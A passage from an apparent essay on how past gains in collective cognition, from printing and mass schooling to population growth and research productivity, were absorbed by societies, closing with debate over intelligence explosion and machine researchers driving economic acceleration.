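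Reading spread much more slowly, and people who were already well off learned first. In northern England the share of gentry who could not sign their names fell from about 30 per cent in 1530 to almost nothing in 1600, when well over 90 per cent of day labourers still could not. Men were also ahead of women. In Amsterdam in 1630, a third of bridegrooms and two-thirds of brides could not sign the marriage register. By 1780 these shares had fallen to 15 and 36 per cent.

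Hanson attributes peaceful change to neighbouring generations having roughly comparable power, and this explanation fits the history of literacy fairly well. In most places children were only a little more literate than their parents. The large gaps were between classes, the sexes, and town and country, and they lasted for centuries.

*Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) found that cities with presses before 1500 grew 60 per cent faster over the following century than otherwise similar cities. Printers could have created this pattern by choosing cities that were about to boom. To test this, Dittmar first looked at growth between 1400 and 1500, and found that the cities that got presses had grown no faster than others after accounting for other differences.

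Because printing was a trade secret that printers carried outwards from Mainz, nearby cities tended to get presses earlier. Distance from Mainz had no clear connection with a city's earlier growth, its size in 1500 or whether it had a university. Dittmar therefore used distance as an instrumental variable, which let him compare cities using only the differences in adoption that distance predicts. His estimate of the growth advantage from printing rose from about 20 percentage points over the century to 78. He found no significant effect when he instead used distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg.

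This is good evidence that printing helped cities grow, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The margin of error around the 78 points runs from about 1 point to more than 200. The benefit was concentrated in ports, where merchants could use the new printed manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping. In cities without a port, the advantage was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Germany, where printing began, cities with early presses grew more slowly than others between 1500 and 1800. Dittmar links their slow growth in the seventeenth century to the Thirty Years War, which printing may have helped to cause.

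### The Reformation, war and witch trials

Martin Luther published his criticisms of the Catholic Church in Wittenberg in 1517. His supporters were the first to use the press on a large scale to build a mass movement, and pamphlets in everyday German made him the first best-selling author. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin tested whether the press helped spread Protestantism. Using distance from Mainz much as Dittmar did, he estimated that a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600 than a city without one.

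Distance from Mainz is a less convincing tool here than for city growth, because Mainz is only 370 kilometres from Wittenberg and people in nearby cities were also more likely to speak Luther's language and hear his preachers. The result therefore depends on how well the analysis separates those influences from the effect of the press. Using different evidence, Dittmar and Seabold found that cities whose printers produced more Protestant works were more likely to change their institutions, and that competition among printers helped to predict what they printed. To get closer to cause and effect, they studied printers' deaths, which changed the competition in a city for reasons unrelated to local religious feeling.

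In the conflicts that followed, the Catholic Church lost its monasteries, courts and authority across much of northern Europe. Leiden lost a third of its population after Spanish forces besieged it in the 1570s. During the Thirty Years War (1618–1648), the population fell by as much as 30 per cent in parts of north-eastern Germany, and the output of German presses fell by roughly 80 per cent.

Historians tie printing more closely to the Reformation than to the wars. Dittmar cites historians who think the Reformation could not have spread without the press, and says the wars therefore cannot be treated simply as an outside shock. But the wars also had other causes. Peter Wilson argues in his history of the Thirty Years War (2009) that the war was not primarily religious and centred on the disputed constitution of the Holy Roman Empire. Catholic France fought alongside Protestant Sweden because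 both wanted to weaken the Habsburg emperors. In France's own religious wars, noble families competed for power around a weak crown.

Europeans had also fought over religious reform before Gutenberg printed a book. The followers of Jan Hus in Bohemia held off several crusades between 1419 and 1434. Their movement stayed mostly within Bohemia and its neighbours, whereas Luther's reached much of Europe within a few years. The press probably made that difference, though the ambitions of rulers did more to keep the armies fighting. Even if printing mattered less than those ambitions, one of the largest gains in collective cognition contributed to one of Europe's worst conflicts.

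Printing spread dangerous errors as well as disputed doctrines. In the 1480s the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual on identifying, trying and executing witches. Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao (2024, *Theory and Society*) studied witch trials in 553 central European cities from 1400 to 1679. They found that cities were more likely to begin trials after nearby printers issued editions of such manuals, and after neighbouring cities began trials. Europe's courts executed some 40,000 to 60,000 people for witchcraft.

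Demand might explain part of the pattern, because printers had good reason to reissue the *Malleus* where people already feared witches. The worst of the trials also came about a century after the manual, during a period of poor harvests and religious conflict. Printers published arguments against the trials too, including books by the physician Johann Weyer in 1563 and the Jesuit Friedrich Spee in 1631. These better arguments eventually prevailed, after tens of thousands of people had died.

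### Literacy and revolution

Most Europeans still could not read when the religious wars broke out, and people heard many of the pamphlets read aloud or retold in sermons. Mass literacy came later, and some scholars connect it with political upheaval. The historian Lawrence Stone observed in 1969 that the English, French and Russian revolutions all came when between one-third and two-thirds of men could read. The French demographer Emmanuel Todd similarly argues that political crises tend to come around the time half of young men become literate. In such a society, sons can read what their fathers cannot, which weakens the fathers' authority.

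Some historical evidence supports the proposed mechanism. Churches taught people to read so they would absorb approved texts, but readers soon began to discuss the scriptures and draw their own conclusions. By the eighteenth century, newspapers in northern Europe had helped create a public opinion that governments had to take into account.

The thesis is a weak forecasting rule, though, because Stone's range is so wide that a country can spend generations inside it. If literacy among English men rose steadily between the textbook's figures for 1600 and 1800, it was about 31 per cent in 1640, slightly below the range, then entered the range in the 1650s and was still there in 1800. The thesis would allow for a revolution at any time in that century and a half, so it is little help in predicting when one will happen.

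Stone also started from countries that had revolutions. Most Scottish men and most Swedish adults learned to read in the eighteenth century without an upheaval like the French one, which is awkward for his thesis. Newspapers don't fit it neatly either. English papers in the eighteenth century were cheap, numerous and largely uncensored, while French papers were expensive and printed political news that the government had approved, yet the revolution happened in France. Illegal pamphlets made up some of the difference there, but the contrast suggests that a government's ability to accommodate criticism mattered at least as much as how many people could read it.

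Growing towns and expanding trade raised the demand for literacy and could also have unsettled governments directly, so it is hard to say how much literacy itself contributed to the unrest. It probably made a revolution easier to organise once people had other reasons to want one.

### How long adjustment took

The Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years War in 1648. If central Europe had adjusted to the religious conflict by then, the adjustment took 131 years from Luther's first protest and almost two centuries from Gutenberg's press. Witch trials continued on a smaller scale into the eighteenth century.

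By 1800 the gains were clear. Books were cheap, cities had grown, and Europeans had built schools, newspapers and scientific societies around the printed word. But nobody alive when the Reformation began in 1517 lived to see the Peace of Westphalia end the Thirty Years' War in 1648, and a child born in Germany in 1600 could have spent most of their adult life in that war.

Some people did very well, including Thomas Platter (1499–1582), who wandered penniless across Europe and began formal schooling only at eighteen. He later worked as a rope maker to pay for books, taught himself Hebrew and Greek, and became a wealthy schoolmaster, professor and printer. A family in the siege of Leiden, in the same century and with the same technology, may have lost everything. Whether Europe absorbed printing smoothly depends on what happened to people like these, however well their descendants lived.

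An observer can also judge too early. In 1510 printing was sixty years old, books cost a third of what they had before the press, and the Reformation had not begun. Anyone assessing printing then would have called it a success.

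## Mass schooling

Many of Europe's early readers had spent little time in a classroom. In 1870, people aged 25 to 64 worldwide had about half a year of schooling on average, according to HumanProgress' *More Years in School*. The average was as high as four years in the United States and Switzerland but below one in France and the United Kingdom. The economists Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee put the world average for 2010 at 8.56 years.

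The average adult therefore gained about seven months of schooling per decade. The early figures are rough. Lee and Lee (2016) reconstructed enrolment in 111 countries between 1820 and 1945 from old censuses and the founding date of each country's oldest school, then used those enrolment figures to estimate how much schooling adults later had. An error of half a year would double the 1870 average or reduce it to zero, but it would hardly change the gain since then.

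Schooling also spread widely. Morrisson and Murtin, in *Education Inequalities and the Kuznets Curves*, found that inequality in years of schooling has fallen rapidly since 1870, entirely because fewer people are illiterate. When they measured schooling by its effect on earnings instead of in years, world inequality in schooling rose, though it remained small compared with income inequality.

### How long it takes to school a workforce

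Teachers cannot put a child through six years of primary school in six months, and few adults go back. A workforce therefore becomes more educated mainly as young people join it and old people retire. Suppose a working life lasts T years and the share of graduates in each new year group jumps from g₀ to g₁. After t years, the share of graduates in the whole workforce is

S(t) = g₀ + (g₁ − g₀) × t/T

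Britain's universities expanded quickly from 1988. Blundell, Green and Jin (2021) report in *The UK as a Technological Follower* that 16 per cent of people born in 1965–69 graduated, compared with 34 per cent of those born ten years later. If that jump had happened all at once, and people worked for forty years, the graduate share of the workforce would have risen from 16 per cent to 20.5 per cent after ten years, 25 per cent after twenty and 34 per cent only after forty.

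The same delay occurred at primary level in Indonesia. Between 1974 and 1978, the government used part of an oil windfall to build more than 61,000 primary schools, doubling the number of schools per child in one of the largest expansions anywhere. Children who were twelve or older in 1974 were mostly too old to benefit. In 1999, 25 years after building began, the oldest men who could have attended the new schools were 37, and they still worked alongside men of up to 60 who had been too old to attend.

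Employers and governments could therefore see an educated generation coming years before it arrived. They could count the children in the classrooms.

### Why graduates' pay held up

If the number of graduates rises and nothing else changes, employers can pay them less. Economists track this with the skill premium, the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages. Acemoglu (1998), in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?*, derives it as

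ω = γ × (Aₕ/Aₗ)^ρ × (H/L)^−(1 − βρ)

H and L are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, and Aₕ and Aₗ measure how productive technology makes each group. The constant γ sets the weight of skill-intensive goods in the economy, β describes how output rises with labour, and ρ describes how easily skilled workers' goods can replace unskilled workers' goods. When ρ is between 0 and 1, which Acemoglu thinks the evidence supports, better technology for skilled workers raises the premium and a larger supply of skilled workers lowers it.

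The size of the fall depends on the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − βρ), which measures how readily employers replace one kind of worker with the other. Most estimates lie between 1 and 2. At 2, the exponent on H/L, the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers, is −½, so quadrupling that ratio would halve skilled workers' pay relative to unskilled workers' if technology did not change.

Acemoglu argues that technology responds to the supply of skilled workers. An inventor pays once to develop a machine and can then sell it to many firms. More skilled workers means a larger market for the tools they use, so inventors put more effort into such tools, which raise the demand for skill. The wage premium for skill should fall at first and then recover as the new tools arrive. If inventors respond strongly enough, it can end up higher than it started.

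In an early example, enrolment and graduation rates at American high schools doubled in the 1910s, and white-collar pay fell sharply relative to blue-collar pay. In the 1920s the supply of high-school skills grew even faster, yet the white-collar premium levelled off and began to rise slightly. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, whose 1995 work Acemoglu cites, concluded that demand for those skills must have grown. New office technology and the growth of industries such as chemicals and electrical machinery probably contributed.

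A stronger test comes from Norway, which began opening regional colleges in 1969. *The Supply of Skill and Endogenous Technical Change* (Carneiro, Liu and Salvanes, 2018) compared each municipality that got a college with a mix of municipalities that did not, weighted to match its earlier trends. Eight years after a college opened, it had about a quarter as many students as the area had college-educated workers in 1970. Even so, skilled workers' relative earnings rose. Older graduates gained first because they competed less directly with the new ones. Local firms also invested more in research and development. The colleges did almost no research at the time, so their graduates are the most likely cause.

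In Britain the share of people with degrees rose from 11 per cent in 1993 to about three times that in 2016. The ratio of graduates to everyone else roughly quadrupled, so even with an elasticity of substitution of 2, graduates' relative pay should have halved if technology had not changed, but it hardly moved. Blundell and colleagues checked whether immigration, women's employment, postgraduate degrees or changes in graduates' ability were hiding a fall, and found that none of these explained the pattern.

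They think British firms copied ways of working that American firms had already developed, in which ordinary staff use information technology to make decisions that managers used to make. British firms could choose between this form and the older, centralised one. As graduates became easier to hire, more firms switched, which absorbed the extra graduates without changing anyone's relative pay. In their model, once every firm has switched, more graduates will lower the graduate wage premium.

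Blundell and colleagues chose this model because it produces a flat premium, so the flat premium cannot count as evidence for it. They tested its other predictions instead. Among people in their early thirties, the share of managers with degrees rose from about 25 per cent in the early 1990s to over 50 per cent after 2010, while the share of graduates working as managers fell from 23 to 19 per cent. The standard model, in which technology simply makes graduates better managers, predicts that the share of graduates working as managers should rise. Workplace surveys also showed that staff in areas with more graduates had more control over their tasks and pace of work, and the link was stronger for staff without degrees.

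More recent evidence mostly agrees. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *New estimates of the impact of undergraduate degrees on lifetime earnings* compares English pupils who took their school exams at sixteen between 2002 and 2013. The share starting a degree by age 21 rose from 32 to 42 per cent, with no sign of a lower earnings premium for the later groups. Bloomberg's *'I regret going to uni'* (2025) reports that graduates' premium over minimum-wage salaries has halved since 2007. The two findings are compatible, because a rising minimum wage can narrow that gap without changing how graduates compare with similar people who skipped university. But Bloomberg also found that a typical single graduate's pay after living costs had fallen 30 per cent, so graduates may be worse off than before even if their premium over similar non-graduates is stable.

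This record supports the claim that societies can absorb more intelligence, but the mechanism does not protect everyone. Acemoglu (2000), *Technical Change, Inequality, and the Labor Market*, uses the same logic to explain why most nineteenth-century inventions replaced skills. Unskilled workers were plentiful in English cities, so it was profitable to introduce machines that they could operate in place of craftsmen. If AI made cognitive labour plentiful, we would expect from this theory that tools and firms would be designed around AI, which might displace human graduates as the machines displaced craftsmen. The first country to absorb superhuman AI will also lack an earlier example to copy, as Britain had in America.

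### Older workers in Indonesia

Few economies can adjust as easily as Norway's or Britain's. In *The Medium Run Effects of Educational Expansion* (2002; final version 2004), Duflo studied how Indonesia's school-building affected men who were too old to benefit from it. She compared their wage growth between 1986 and 1999 in districts that received many new schools and districts that received few.

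A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of workers who had finished primary school lowered older men's wages by an estimated 3.8 to 10 per cent and raised their participation in formal (wage) employment by 4 to 7 per cent. Duflo's explanation is that educated young men left farming and self-employment for wage jobs, older men moved with them, and investment in machinery and other capital did not keep up. The pay gap between men with and without primary schooling did not change noticeably, so the downward pressure on wages seems to have affected both groups.

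These comparisons are between districts, so they don't show that most older men took pay cuts. Their average real wage rose by about half between 1986 and 1997, before a financial crisis reversed much of the gain. In a fast-growing economy, the losers may have got smaller rises rather than cuts. Growth will not always soften the loss, and any individual worker would struggle to tell why their pay was lagging.

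The estimates are also uncertain. The negative effect on wages was statistically significant only in rural areas, and only by a lenient standard. *Does Putting Kids in School Now Put Money in Their Pockets Later?* (Roodman, 2022) re-examined Duflo's better-known 2001 study, which had found that the programme raised the schooling and pay of boys young enough to use the new schools. It corrected data for about a tenth of districts and allowed for similarities between men from the same place. Its 95 per cent confidence interval for the return to a year of schooling ran from −44 to +164 per cent, compared with 1 to 15 per cent in Duflo's study.

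Roodman was sceptical at that point, but softened slightly in the full reanalysis, *Schooling and Labor Market Consequences of School Construction in Indonesia* (2022, revised 2025). It concludes, with less confidence than Duflo had, that the schools probably raised education and thereby wages. Akresh, Halim and Kleemans (2018), in *Long-term and Intergenerational Effects of Education*, also found lasting effects in data from 2016, when men exposed to the programme were more likely to hold formal jobs. None of this work retests the result for older workers. That result is plausible, and a useful warning that a gain can hurt people who don't share in it, but it should not be given much weight on its own.

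### Years in school and what pupils learned

Eight extra years of schooling is an enormous change, but it does not measure how much collective cognition grew. Barro and Lee (2013), in *A New Data Set of Educational Attainment in the World, 1950-2010*, estimated that each additional year raises a country's output by 5 to 12 per cent. To reduce the chance that this estimate reflected rich countries buying more schooling, they predicted each country's education from that of the parents' generation ten years before. If those returns held for the whole period since 1870, eight years would multiply output by about 1.5 to 2.5. That would be a large contribution, though world income per person has grown by much more.

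Lant Pritchett, then an economist at the World Bank, doubted that schooling had contributed even that much. In *Where Has All the Education Gone?* (2001), he found that output per worker did not grow faster in countries whose workers gained more schooling, even though educated individuals earned more almost everywhere. He suggested three reasons, which could apply in different countries. Educated people might be taking jobs that paid well but produced little, such as posts in a bloated or corrupt bureaucracy. Demand for skill might have stayed flat while supply grew. Or the schools might have taught very little.

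Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann have made the strongest case for poor teaching as the explanation. They compared countries' economic growth since 1960 with their scores in international mathematics and science tests. A country that scored one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points a year faster, and once they accounted for scores, years of schooling explained almost nothing more about growth. Over forty years, an extra two points a year would make income more than twice what it would otherwise have been.

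That is probably too large to be the effect of teaching alone. Well-run countries may have both good schools and good economic policy, and students took many of the tests after much of the growth had happened. The schooling figures have problems too. Duflo notes that poor data and badly chosen equations can both distort comparisons between countries, and errors in the data would tend to hide a real effect of schooling. Still, attending school is clearly not the same as learning. Roodman observes that many pupils in poorer countries lack minimal literacy and numeracy even after half a century of school expansion.

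Anyone who cites mass schooling as a huge gain that society absorbed has to show that the gain was huge. If many pupils learned little, ability rose less than enrollment figures suggest, and societies' success in absorbing that rise is weaker evidence that they could absorb a large one from AI. Pritchett's bureaucrats suggest it is also possible for a society to acquire more able people and waste their abilities.

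### Schooling and unrest

In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that modernisation could destabilise a country even as it made people better off. Schools, newspapers and city life draw people into politics and raise their expectations, but the parties, courts and civil services that could handle their demands take longer to build. Huntington expected riots, coups and revolts where institutions fell behind, and these were common in the new states of the 1950s and 1960s. Many of these states were also poor, ethnically divided and newly free of colonial rule, so schooling is only one of several possible causes.

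Peter Turchin, who studies long cycles in history, argues that a society becomes unstable when it trains more people for elite positions than there are positions. Those who miss out have the education, contacts and ambition to organise against those in power. In 2010 Turchin warned that the United States was heading for a peak of instability around 2020.

This idea is hard to test, as the case of British graduates shows. Their share of the population tripled while a smaller fraction of them became managers, which sounds like a surplus elite. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that about 20 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men who start a degree will end up financially worse off for it. Yet the average graduate kept their pay advantage, and British institutions did not collapse. A defender of Turchin could answer that trouble takes time, or that a degree no longer makes anyone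 elite. We can't check either reply without knowing how large a surplus must be, and how long it must last, to be dangerous.

Studies across countries have linked schooling to both peace and unrest. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2004), found that civil wars were less likely to start where more boys attended secondary school. They reasoned that young men with prospects give up more by joining a rebellion. Filipe Campante and Davin Chor, in *Why Was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (2012), linked the uprisings of 2011 to the combination of rapidly rising schooling and poor job prospects in countries such as Egypt and Tunisia. Perhaps schooling makes people less willing to take up arms and more willing to protest, particularly when the jobs they studied for do not exist. Peaceful countries also find it easier to keep schools open, which may explain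 part of the link between schooling and fewer civil wars.

Mass schooling seems to have gone more smoothly than printing. No war followed from it as closely as the Reformation's wars followed from the press. But schooling did not make countries safe. Germany had one of the best-schooled populations in the world when it started the Second World War.

### Norms taught along with skills

One reason for the relative calm may be that governments designed schools partly to produce it. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), Agustina Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars, when rulers feared disorder. Paglayan argues that these rulers wanted children to learn obedience and respect for the state as well as reading. Roodman suspects a similar motive behind Indonesia's presidential order of 1973, which specified even the design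 of the desks. Suharto had taken power in a bloody coup and ruled an ethnically divided archipelago.

Lessons of this kind can work. China introduced new politics textbooks province by province between 2004 and 2010, so *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2017) could compare university students who had used them with students who had not. Students who had used the new books viewed China's government more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended.

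The timing of schooling probably helps to pass on norms as much as the content does. Children start school at five or six, already speaking the local language and attached to a family, and depend on adults for another decade or more. By the time they are skilled enough to compete for anyone's job, they have spent years among the people whose society they are joining. Mass schooling therefore offers no example of a society gaining skilled people without a long chance to pass on its norms to them. People who arrive already educated elsewhere are a closer example.

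But socialisation has limits. Students led many of the protests that worried Huntington, and a government's lessons compete with those of other groups. *Islam and the State* (2020), by Samuel Bazzi, Masyhur Hilmy and Benjamin Marx, found that Indonesia's Islamic organisations responded to the new state schools by opening more schools of their own, with more religious teaching. Many pupils who finished state primary school went on to Islamic secondary schools. The programme had aimed partly to build a secular national identity, and the paper concluded that this competition undermined that aim.

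## Population growth and the number of researchers

Collective cognition has also grown because there are more people. About 4 million were alive in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 5.3 billion in 1990. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer argued that for most of history population growth led to more population growth, because more people have more ideas and better ideas make it possible to feed more people.

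### Kremer's model

Kremer began with an assumption from Thomas Malthus, that technology limits how many people the land can feed. If the amount of land is fixed, output is

Y = A × p^α

Here A is the level of technology, p is the population, and α is less than 1, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. When income per person rises above a certain level, the population grows until income falls back to that level. Each level of technology therefore supports one population size. If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports 1/(1 − α), or 3, per cent more people.

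Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million, so twice as many people will improve everyone's technology twice as fast:

growth rate of A = g × p

where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two assumptions together gives

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

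In this model, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, whereas bacteria with unlimited food double at regular intervals.

To test this, Kremer used estimates of world population for 37 periods from one million BC to the 1980s. Population grew about 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each additional billion people. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, large populations would have grown no faster than small ones. At the estimated rates, a population of 170 million would double in nearly 800 years, one billion in about 130, and three billion in 44. The pattern also held in the data after 200 BC alone and in three other sets of population estimates. The Mongol conquests, the Black Death and the fall of China's Ming dynasty each interrupted growth without changing the long-run trend.

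Taken literally, the equation makes population infinite on a specific date. In 1960 the engineers Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated the date, presumably as a joke, as Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead been slowing since the 1960s.

Kremer's fuller model allows for the slowdown. People can only have children so fast, so technology eventually improves faster than the population can grow, and incomes rise. At high incomes people choose to have fewer children. This change, the demographic transition, broke the link between output and the number of people thinking.

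### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer also found something close to a natural experiment. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges that had connected several parts of the world. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by the time Columbus brought them back into contact.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
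|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.00068 | 0 | 0 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology. The Americas had cities, farms and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order.

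That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because large landmasses have other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Kremer's model also fits the regions poorly in quantitative terms. To match the density of the Old World, he had to make the effect of population more than six times as strong as in his long-run test. Even then, the model predicted less than a sixth of the actual density of the Americas. But Tasmania's lost tools suggest that a small, isolated population struggles to keep the knowledge it has, let alone add to it.

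Another weakness of the long-run test is that nobody counted most of these people. Brad De Long noted in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (1998) that nearly all long-run population estimates are close together, but that this shows only "that they are the same". Roodman explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that they agree because scholars have copied and adjusted one another's figures. One set of uncertainty ranges he uses is ±25 per cent for 1700, ±75 per cent for the year 1 and ±100 per cent for 10,000 BC.

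Kremer's oldest figures come from a 1960 magazine article, and newer ones may be no better. Roodman checked a 1984 estimate of half a million people in the period before 500,000 BC and found that the land area and density behind it multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to the estimate's author, the author readily assumed that the paper contained an error.

Kremer points out that random errors of this kind would tend to hide his pattern, and nobody doubts that growth was far slower in prehistory than in 1960. The exact strength of the relationship is less certain. Roodman used a different statistical method and only the data since 10,000 BC, and estimated an effect about half as strong. By his estimate, doubling the population would raise its growth rate by roughly 40 per cent instead of 100.

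### Growth modes and an exploding forecast

In Kremer's equation, growth speeds up continuously. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) instead describes world output as a few long periods of steady growth, with a jump in the growth rate between each. Hanson later inferred from these growth modes (foraging, farming and industry) that the economy might next double every few months.

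The 1998 paper shows how much this inference depends on the choice of curve. Hanson's preferred fit uses three modes and predicts that the economy would double every one to two weeks in the next mode. Industry's underlying doubling time in this fit is 6.3 years, which the economy has yet to reach because the transition from farming is so gradual. Another fit adds a mode that Hanson found hard to interpret, with a doubling time of 58 years. Its predictions for the next mode's doubling time range from less than three weeks to four years. Both curves fit the past data with average errors below 2 per cent.

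Hanson also checked what each curve would have predicted from the data up to 1900. World output rose 37-fold over the following century. The four-mode curve predicted a 35-fold rise. His preferred curve predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it misdated the industrial transition by forty years. The start of the next mode is no easier to date. If each mode lasts until output has doubled as many times as in an earlier mode, a new one should already have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting the doublings puts it around 2070. Two past transitions can support only a weak forecast, and a later version of the abstract says that the data "weakly" suggest a new mode within the next century.

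Roodman returned to continuous acceleration, but used world output where Kremer had used population, and allowed for luck:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Here s measures how much output people reinvest, δ allows for decay, and B describes how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55. With that value and no decay or shocks, each doubling of output takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 12 years, the next takes about 8 and the one after that less than 6, and infinitely many would fit into 38 years. In his fitted model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

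Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He takes the result as a challenge to the usual forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less. He also shows that the model underestimates growth during the industrial revolution and increasingly overestimates it after 1960. When he used only data up to 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031. Adding data up to 2019 moved it to 2047. Because the date moved back almost as fast as time passed, it should not be relied on as a forecast.

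The model also leaves out limits on natural resources. When Roodman added a resource that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed to nothing. He concludes that the world economy is probably less stable, in both directions, than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

The last century gives good reason to expect steadier growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from an idea-production equation that many economists use:

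growth rate of A = a × S

If researchers' productivity is constant, twice as many researchers should make technology improve twice as fast. Bloom and colleagues measured American research effort by dividing spending on research and similar work by the wages of highly educated workers. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, this effort rose 23-fold, while the growth rate of technology fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41.

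They found the same trend in narrower fields. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but the version of their paper published in 2020 reports that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for seed yields, and it also fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms they studied. A follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund (2020), cited by the blog Nintil, also found a decline outside the United States.

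To allow for this, economists make each discovery depend on how much people have already discovered:

growth rate of A = a × S × A^(−β)

Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1 for the American economy. Suppose technology is growing by 1 per cent a year, and the number of researchers suddenly rises a hundredfold and then stays there. The growth rate first jumps to 100 per cent a year, but the equation then brings it down quickly:

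| Years after the rise | Technology (start = 1) | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2.4 | 2.0 | 12% |
| 23 | 4.0 | 1.4% |
| 32 | 4.4 | 1.0% |

After 32 years, a hundred times as many researchers have made technology a little over four times better, and its growth rate is back where it started. With no extra researchers, technology would have improved by about a quarter. To keep the growth rate steady, the number of researchers has to keep rising. American research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year, which by this equation supports technological growth of 4.3/3.1, or 1.4 per cent a year.

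Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends partly on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues count one as a fixed percentage improvement, and they admit that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions that benchmark. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that technology normally improves by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth falls even if researchers add as much as ever. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that assuming this pattern gives better long-term forecasts. But in Philippon's account the yearly amount jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so growth can still accelerate occasionally.

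### Civilisation as a self-improving system

The runaway machine self-improvement that Chalmers described is known as an intelligence explosion. In 2017 François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher, published the essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who disliked it, Chollet argued that most intelligence lies in culture rather than in individuals, and that intelligence can't improve itself explosively because humanity has not done so.

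The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, agreed that exceptional intelligence alone rarely changes history. But he thought science had been accelerating because scientists use their discoveries to make more discoveries. For example, quantum physics helped engineers build computers, which physicists now use for simulations. He added that simulating a larger population of average people at a higher speed would speed up science.

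Chollet's claim fits the period since the 1930s, when research effort grew enormously and technological progress did not speed up, but it fits the longer record poorly. Population growth averaged 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and reached 2 per cent in the 1960s. The growth of the industrial economy would have seemed explosive to a farmer in 3000 BC. Even if most intelligence lies in culture, millions of AI systems contributing to that culture could still add a great deal to it.

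The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the claim that self-improving machines will keep getting more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he uses population growth as a warning against extrapolation. Anyone who had extended the twentieth-century trend would have been badly wrong, because in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

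Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and for less than one in the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help much, because the problems themselves get harder. Physical limits also slow progress, since factories and power plants take time to build.

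A single bottleneck could slow everything down. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. This is a strong objection to the idea of a machine improving itself a millionfold, but a weaker one to the idea of a change that would overwhelm existing institutions, since even a tenfold speedup of the whole economy would cut its doubling time from 15 years to 18 months.

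Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of a player's strength. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so steady gains in rating mean exponential gains in those odds. Progress looks slow when measured by rating and fast when measured by odds, and neither measures how much a machine could change the world.

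### When output can buy researchers

Progress could still accelerate despite falling research productivity if the number of researchers rose fast enough. Before the demographic transition, extra output fed extra people, some of whom had new ideas. Now extra output mostly makes existing people richer. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Research effort has still grown because governments and firms moved more people into research and trained them for longer. That can't continue once everyone able to do research is doing it.

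If machines could do research, people could once again turn output into researchers by building more machines. Those machines would improve technology, which would raise output and pay for still more machines. Roodman's model shows when this loop accelerates. In its simplest case, growth speeds up if

β × F < 1

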